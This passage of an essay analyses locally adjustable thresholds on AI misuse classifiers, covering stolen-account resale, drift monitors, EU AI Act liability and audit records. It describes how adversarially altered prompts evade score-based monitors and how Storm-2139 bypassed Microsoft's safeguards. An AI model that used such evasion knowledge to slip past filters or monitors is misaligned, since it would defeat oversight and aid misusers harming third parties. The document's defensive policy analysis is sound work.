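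Malicious reports can make a content filter stricter as well. If a coordinated group reports 100 harmless posts by members of a minority, a deployer with 100 harmful posts per million will think it has 200 and halve the evidence it requires to filter a post. If it also retrains the filter on those reports, half of the examples labeled harmful will be the minority's ordinary speech.

Checking rare labels takes little time, since one person can review 100 reports in under an hour at 30 seconds each. Trained reviewers who label a random sample without seeing reports or appeals are harder to manipulate, because outsiders control only the text. Their labeling works well for abuse but poorly for many misuse requests, which look the same whether a professional tester or a criminal sends them.

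### Stolen access

A relaxed setting usually belongs to an account, so anyone who takes over the account also gets the setting. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a growing trade in stolen access to AI models. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that victims came from finance, retail, technology and transport, and that some faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) reports that some victims' bills reached $1 million before they lost or cut off the access. It also describes a service called Jet Night that sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, which Google believes runs on stolen keys.

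When thieves resell a company's API key, the deployment population changes without the company's knowledge. A classifier calibrated for a bank's staff, for example, may then be screening requests from hundreds of strangers.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members of a network it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to enter AI accounts. They altered the services and resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images. Of the seven unnamed users it describes, three apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules, so some people who buy stolen access may only want a cheap AI service.

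None of these cases shows that thieves picked victims for their relaxed filters. Storm-2139 built tools to get around Microsoft's safeguards, and those tools would have been less useful on an account that already had the safeguards switched off. The contractors who obtained a key to one of Anthropic's models without biology classifiers are a closer case. Accounts with relaxed filters are probably worth more to some thieves, but it's hard to say how much more.

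A single stolen account can invalidate the reasoning for relaxing a filter. Suppose a security company has 75 approved users, the limit in the middle tier of Anthropic's cyber programme, and each sends 1,000 requests a month. If 1 request in 50,000 is harmful, the company sends one or two harmful requests a month. If a thief then uses one account to send 300 more, the base rate rises to about 1 in 250. A request that had a 2% chance of being harmful when only verified staff used the accounts now has an 80% chance.

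Companies can notice resale from large bills like those in Google's cases. They are less likely to notice a thief who wants only a few dozen dangerous answers, because those would add very little to the bill.

### What a monitor can see

Supporters of local recalibration could reply that a deployer can monitor its traffic and tighten the filter when something changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set of scores from harmless requests:

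D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

The monitor compares the share of reference scores at or below each value x with the share of recent scores at or below x, and D is the largest difference between the two. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.3 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit chosen from tests on harmless traffic.

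Leong ran 800 trials with four classifiers and five kinds of change, including rephrased requests and mixed languages. In 86.8% of trials, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream of harmless requests. It never missed a change, and the remaining trials failed because of false alarms. With the shorter window, the monitor took about 40 requests on average to raise an alarm.

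Detecting the change in these trials was much easier than detecting a few misusers, because each stream switched from harmless requests to mostly harmful ones. When Leong mixed new requests into harmless traffic, the monitor detected the change reliably only when they made up about 20% of the stream. In a simulation, a method that adds up small deviations over time detected a share of 4% after about 930 requests. If harmful requests rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, their share would still be far below either level. At 1 in 1,000, about nine in ten windows of 100 requests contain no harmful request.

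Even with labels, Sandoval and Topcu's alarm for a new category of harm typically went off only once that category had reached about 11.5% of traffic.

Attackers who fool the classifier can also evade a monitor that relies on its scores. Leong assembled 22 harmful prompts that had been altered to make one classifier score them as safe. That classifier's monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 trials. The set is small, but the result is unsurprising, because the monitor cannot distinguish a harmful request with a safe score from a harmless one.

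Varied traffic causes the opposite problem. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Leong constructed this mixture rather than using logged traffic, and tested only one classifier. After Leong reset the alarm threshold using representative traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. The monitor therefore needs recalibration on local data too. But if that data already includes requests from misusers, the deployer will calibrate the monitor to treat those requests as normal.

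### The same text from different people

Even a perfect monitor of incoming text can't detect every important change. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that act only when they are confident enough. It measures precision, the share of actions that are correct, and coverage, the share of cases in which the system acts. The test used models that sort users' requests by purpose, with a precision target of 90%.

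In one experiment, researchers raised the share of requests that fitted none of the system's categories to 30%, and precision fell to 75.3%. When they corrected for this known rate, precision recovered to 93.5%, but the system acted in only 45.5% of cases. When they had to estimate the rate, the system acted in 68.7% of cases, but precision reached only 86.7%, below the target. A deployer could respond to a wave of misuse in a similar way, by sending more requests to human reviewers or refusing them.

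In another experiment, Priye and colleagues left the requests unchanged but turned some correct results into errors, so unlabelled requests showed no sign of the change. When 5% of the relevant results changed, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, with coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, the system could no longer meet its target on any traffic. A monitor that labelled 5% of requests detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

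These experiments didn't involve harmful text, so the exact figures may not apply to safety classifiers, but the distinction does. If more strangers ask a public chatbot for exploit code, the mix of requests changes, and a monitor might detect it. If a thief uses a security tester's account to ask for the same code as the tester, the text stays the same but its likely use changes, and neither the monitor nor reviewers who see only the text can detect that. The deployer needs information about the sender, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a target that the company has no contract to test.

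Attackers can also greatly increase the number of examples needed to show that a filter still works. Priye and colleagues calculated how many examples a deployer needs for a good chance of certifying each of 50 groups when the permitted error rate is 10%. If the true error rate is 5%, the deployer needs 450 examples per group. If the true rate rises to 9%, which is still within the limit, it needs 13,407.

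### Closed deployments

The medical analogy works much better for a deployment that outsiders can't enter. People don't take jobs at a security company to get access to a lenient filter, so a higher threshold attracts few new misusers. Employees also have more to lose than an anonymous user who can open another account, so a less sensitive filter is enough to deter them. The company can ask trusted staff to label its data, and with 75 users it can investigate each person's unusual behaviour instead of waiting for its overall traffic to change.

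Account theft erases this advantage only if it's common. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests from the general public is harmful. At that rate, the company's 75,000 monthly requests would include 75 harmful ones, whereas its verified staff send one or two. If a thief sends 300 harmful requests after taking over an account, this would have to happen in about one month out of four to raise the company's average to the public rate. If it happened in one month out of a hundred, the average would be about 1 in 17,000, which is three times the rate without theft but still far below the public rate.

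A disastrous month can be hard to see in an average, so the company also has to limit what one stolen account can do. Cutting the account off after a day instead of a month would reduce the 300 harmful requests to about ten. Insiders, like the scientists Anthropic blocked, are harder to stop. For the most dangerous biology requests, the harm from even one successful insider could outweigh years of convenience for everyone else.

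Schools are similarly closed. Pupils may try to get around the chatbot's content filter, but they can't easily move to the school with the weakest one, and most of the harm from a miss stays within the school. The school's own base rate is therefore a reasonable guide for setting the filter, as long as staff check the labels. Public chatbots lack these protections, and a closed tool loses them if the company builds it into a product for customers or leaves the tool's access key in published code. As a precaution, the company can apply the relaxed threshold only on its own devices and network, so that a stolen key used elsewhere gets the default filter.

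## Who answers for a locally changed filter

Some companies won't take precautions like these. Suppose a software company offers a coding assistant to the public. A provider built the assistant's misuse classifier and set its default threshold at 0.5, and a cloud company hosts it. Customers complain about blocked requests, so the software company raises the threshold to 0.7. A user then asks for help with ransomware, the classifier scores the request 0.62, so the assistant answers. Two months later the user locks a hospital's records and demands money.

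| | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The classifier's error rates on its own test set | The classifier, the default and the range of settings | How well the filter works at 0.5 |
| Cloud company | The setting, if it keeps logs | Hosting and account access | When the threshold changed, and from which account |
| Software company | Its customers' complaints | The threshold, and who could sign up | Why it made the change, and that complaints fell |
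| Hospital | That someone had attacked it | Nothing | Its losses, but probably not which chatbot helped |

The score of 0.62 is the most useful evidence, because it shows that the default would have blocked the request. If the score had been 0.35, the request would have passed at either setting, and the failure would lie with the classifier. But if nobody kept the score, investigators have only averages to go on. When a deployer raises a threshold, the share of misses that result from the change is

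(default sensitivity − new sensitivity) / (1 − new sensitivity)

If a local change lowers a filter's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the filter misses 40 of every 100 harmful requests, 20 of which it would have missed anyway. The chance that the change let a particular missed request through is 50%. If sensitivity falls only to 70%, the chance is one in three. A court that asked whether the change more likely than not let the request through would then answer no in every victim's case, even though the deployer had increased the number of misses by half.

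### Providers and deployers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also divides duties between providers and deployers, but it sets the boundary between them differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer as one who uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and launches it under its own brand is therefore usually its legal provider. The software company in the example was probably already a provider before it changed the threshold.

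The status brings few duties unless the system is "high-risk". That category covers safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems used in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A coding assistant is usually not high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for systems in the eight areas have been postponed to 2 December 2027.

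Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer or other third party takes on the duties of a high-risk provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

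The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help the new provider. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A deployer that took over responsibility for a filter would need all three.

### Whether a new threshold counts

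A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention thresholds or distinguish between loosening and tightening a filter, so a stricter setting could count if it made the system much less accurate for one group of users.

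Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, proposes that official guidance should list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including reconfigured input and output filters and "changes to safety thresholds". He also describes a human resources department that uses its vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting candidates. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same, and Schnurr leaves open whether it is a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page points towards a broad reading, because the recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance. However, the definition of substantial modification requires that compliance "is affected", and recitals guide the reading of a law without overriding it.

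The most natural reading is that a deployer remains a deployer if it moves a threshold within a range that the provider assessed in advance. If it moves the threshold outside that range and performance suffers, it may become the provider. For high-risk systems, the limits of the permitted range would then also mark where legal responsibility changes hands. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice for this reason. A provider that assesses a wide range must do more testing and keeps responsibility for more settings, while one that assesses a single threshold leaves the burden with any customer that moves it.

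The original provider might not hear about the change. Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider. The new provider has to register a high-risk system in an EU database, but that only helps if it realises it has become the provider.

### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the coding assistant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Changing a threshold uses almost none. According to BioDiritto, an Italian site on law and the life sciences, the compute figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.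 A separate filter isn't part of the model, so the argument that switching off a weapons filter changes the model's systemic risk looks weak.

After most local changes, the model's original provider therefore remains its provider, but isn't responsible for everything its customers do. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that a modified model complies when the change is too small to create a new model.

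Providers of the most capable models have wider duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. The model's provider must assess and reduce EU-wide risks, including those from its use. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering, continuous monitoring, phased access and safeguards for downstream tools among the code's measures, and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions tools that help other deployers reduce systemic risk.

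These measures don't seem to rule out filters that customers can adjust. But a provider that tells the regulator its model is safe because of a filter should also explain what happens when a customer loosens it. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code makes each provider decide who inside the company oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who checks the work of the others. A provider could use this to make one person answerable for the settings its customers choose. All four roles are within the provider, so they don't determine what the customer must do.

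The provider also has to report serious incidents, even when the AI system contributed only indirectly. These include deaths, serious harm to health and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack on the hospital could well qualify, but in the example only the attacker knows that the assistant helped, so the provider wouldn't know to report it.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

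On 2 December 2026, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans came after public anger over such images. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations by EU, British and Irish regulators into images like those made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Breaking the bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its global turnover, according to Euronews (2026).

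The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law's separate tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban if it designed the system to make this material. It also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the material.

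The explanatory text in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. Under that text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent production of the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This is much closer to a performance standard for filters than anything in the rules on modification.

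Suppose an art platform raises the threshold on its sexual-content filter because painters complain, and some users then make fake nude images of classmates. If the platform built the service under its own name, it is the provider and has to defend the new threshold as adequate. If it only uses a vendor's finished system for lawful purposes, it hasn't broken the ban. The vendor may be liable instead, since moving a slider is hardly a significant technical modification. Vendors now have a strong reason to lock this filter or restrict its range, as Google already does for child sexual abuse material.

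Before the law was final, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) objected that holding companies liable for every conceivable use would be a problem, because nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard. The final wording partly meets this objection by requiring reasonable safeguards instead of perfect ones. But the safeguards must also "reliably prevent" the material, and no court has yet decided how many misses that allows.

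### Hospitals that alter a vendor's model

The EU's rules for medical devices are stricter about local changes. Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations if the change may affect the device's compliance. A hospital that retrained a vendor's diagnostic software could fall under this rule. Schnurr recommends that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the AI Act, borrow from existing EU guidance on medical software, which has a flowchart and examples of significant and minor changes. Similar guidance for filters could specify, for instance, whether a threshold change that lowers sensitivity by two percentage points counts as minor.

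In the United States, the FDA long expected manufacturers to keep an approved algorithm unchanged, or "locked". In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) accept that this keeps out harmful updates but point out that a locked model can get worse as patients and treatments change. A manufacturer can now get certain changes approved in advance, but that approval doesn't cover a change that a hospital devises itself.

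Rules that examine one device at a time can still miss a failure. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors:

1. The first system estimates each patient's risk before an operation.
2. The second uses that estimate when it recommends a dose of anaesthetic.
3. The third watches patients afterwards, and raises an alarm sooner for those with a high risk estimate.
4. The fourth uses the alarm system's results to help allocate beds.

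The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan agreed in advance, and the model's estimates for elderly patients improve. The alarm system may do worse, because its designers tested it with the old estimates. Every vendor has followed the rules, and only the hospital can notice the problem.

Many companies use a fast classifier to decide which conversations a slower, more accurate one should examine. If a deployer raises the threshold on the first classifier, the second never receives some of the harmful conversations it would have caught. The second classifier's sensitivity in the vendor's tests stays the same, so those tests don't reveal the missed conversations, and someone has to be responsible for testing the two classifiers together.

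### What contracts can shift

Providers can use contracts to pass duties to their customers, such as the duty to report suspected misuse that OpenAI's biology programme includes. A contract can also require the customer to repay the provider for any damages. But it binds only the companies that agree to it, so the hospital in the ransomware example could still sue either company, and a regulator could still act.

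For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act expressly allows contracts to allocate the provider's duties differently when a company puts its own name on someone else's system. It has no such wording for substantial modifications or changes of purpose, so a deployer that makes either probably can't hand those duties back by contract.

However, if a provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, it owes no documentation or test access to a customer that does so anyway. That customer then has all the duties of a provider but little of the information it needs to fulfil them. A ban in the small print may not be enough if the provider's marketing encourages the forbidden use. According to datalawgy, in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission would then treat the high-risk use as part of the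 system's intended purpose.

A company that supplies a safety classifier for a high-risk system, such as software that grades exams, also needs a written agreement with that system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether a supplier that forbids high-risk use still has this duty. Free, open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, and many open safety classifiers are adapted from such models. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which could usefully include a table of error rates at each permitted threshold.

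A customer's promise to cover the provider is also limited by what the customer can pay. If the hospital's losses come to €50 million and the software company has €1 million, the company's promise is worth at most €1 million. A provider that allows small customers to loosen a misuse classifier should therefore ask them to carry insurance or keep the responsibility itself. A contract that makes the customer liable for everything also gives the provider less reason to improve the classifier, and the customer can't improve it.

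### Flag rates that all look alike

Local thresholds can also hide misuse from anyone monitoring many deployments at once. Suppose three deployers use the classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and its scores again form two overlapping bell curves. Each deployer then adjusts its threshold to flag exactly 1% of its traffic, perhaps because its reviewers can't read more.

| Per million requests | School | Bank | Public chatbot |
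|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold | 10,089 | 10,890 | 27,800 |
| Flagged after local tuning | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful requests missed at the shared threshold | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmful requests missed after local tuning | 10 | 106 | about 10,100 |

At the shared threshold, the public chatbot's flag rate stands out. After local tuning, all three flag rates are the same, and the chatbot misses half of its harmful requests. A regulator that saw only the flag rates would have no reason to look more closely at the chatbot.

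For rare harms, flag rates are a poor guide to misuse even when every deployer uses the same threshold. The bank receives ten times as many harmful requests as the school, but its flag rate is only about 8% higher. A small difference in how the two groups of users write could produce the same gap.

Intensive-care units face a similar problem. They use severity scores such as APACHE to predict how many patients will die, given how ill they were on arrival, and then divide actual deaths by predicted deaths. Suppose the score predicts 150 deaths in each of two units, but 120 patients die in one and 180 in the other. The ratios are 0.8 and 1.2, so the second unit has to explain its excess deaths. If each unit recalibrates the score to its own patients, the predictions become 120 and 180, and both ratios become exactly 1, which hides any difference in the quality of care.

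The shared score may be unfair to the second unit, because its patients may be sicker in ways the score doesn't measure. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other and receive similar care. Baseline risk and the effects of predictors can therefore differ between hospitals. A ratio of 1.2 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the care was bad.

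Hospitals can keep two versions of a score, a local one for predicting outcomes and a shared one for comparisons. Deployers can do the same with a filter. The system blocks requests that score above the local threshold, and also counts how many exceed a fixed reference threshold and sends that number to the provider. The provider can then compare deployments without reading anyone's conversations. This works as long as all the deployers use the same version of the classifier. A deployer that refits its classifier would have to run the original alongside it, just as the hospitals that tested Epic's new sepsis model ran the old model alongside the new one.

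### Signing for a setting

Supporters of local control can argue that accountability is weaker under a uniform filter. A deployer that installs one can say that it used the vendor's default, and the vendor can say that the filter does well on average. Neither has to find out how well it works for the people who use the product. In Singapore, a filter could miss 44% of harmful comments without anyone noticing. If the deployer had to test the filter locally, publish the results and have a named manager sign off on the threshold, someone would have to know the miss rate.

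Feng, Phillips and colleagues similarly propose that each hospital have a unit responsible for monitoring its algorithms, with the power to revise or suspend them. The unit would use control charts, which plot a measure such as the error rate over time and trigger an alarm when it leaves its normal range. Staff would then look for the cause with help from clinicians, statisticians and the model's developers. A deployer could mark every threshold change on such a chart. If flags fell by half on the day of a change, the new setting would be the likely cause. A fall during a week without threshold changes would suggest that the traffic was different.

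Central control doesn't guarantee accountability either, since no customer was involved when Anthropic lost track of its own biology classifiers for eleven months.

A deployer's signature is useful only if there is good evidence behind it, though. Debray and colleagues cite a review of prediction models for COVID-19 in which 79% of the published validation studies had fewer than 100 events, even though those researchers had access to hospital records during a pandemic. A deployer that signs for a misuse classifier after finding two harmful requests has accepted responsibility without learning much about the risk. The deployer also writes its own report. The argument for local accountability is fairly strong for a school's bullying filter, because teachers and parents can challenge the report, but it is weaker for a misuse classifier, because the people with most reason to challenge the report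 don't know that it exists.

### Records that would settle a dispute

Either arrangement needs records that let an outsider reconstruct what happened.

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Settings history | Classifier version, threshold for each category, time of each change and the account that made it | Who loosened the filter, and when |
| Reasons | The evidence for the change, the costs the deployer assumed and the name of the person who approved it | Whether the deployer considered harm to outsiders |
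| Reference test | Sensitivity and false-positive rate before and after the change, on a test set shared by all deployers | What the deployer could have known about the extra misses |
| Scores | The score of every request, including those that passed | Whether the default would have blocked a particular request |
| Incident reports | What happened, the score and setting at the time, and who received the report | Whether the provider could have warned other deployers |

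The scores are probably the record companies are least likely to keep, because nobody reviews a request that passed. Fourteen scores and an identifier need only about 100 bytes, so a million requests a month would fill about 100 megabytes. To protect privacy, the deployer could store a cryptographic fingerprint of each request instead of its text. If the police later found the conversation on the attacker's computer, they could match it to the fingerprint and look up the score, but only if they had the exact wording.

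The deployer shouldn't be the only one that holds these records, since it has the most to lose from some of them. In the ransomware example, the cloud company could keep the settings history and the scores, and the provider could run the reference test and keep the results. They would also have to agree on how long to keep the records. The hospital discovered the attack two months after the assistant answered the request, so if the cloud company kept its logs for only 30 days, they would have been gone by then.
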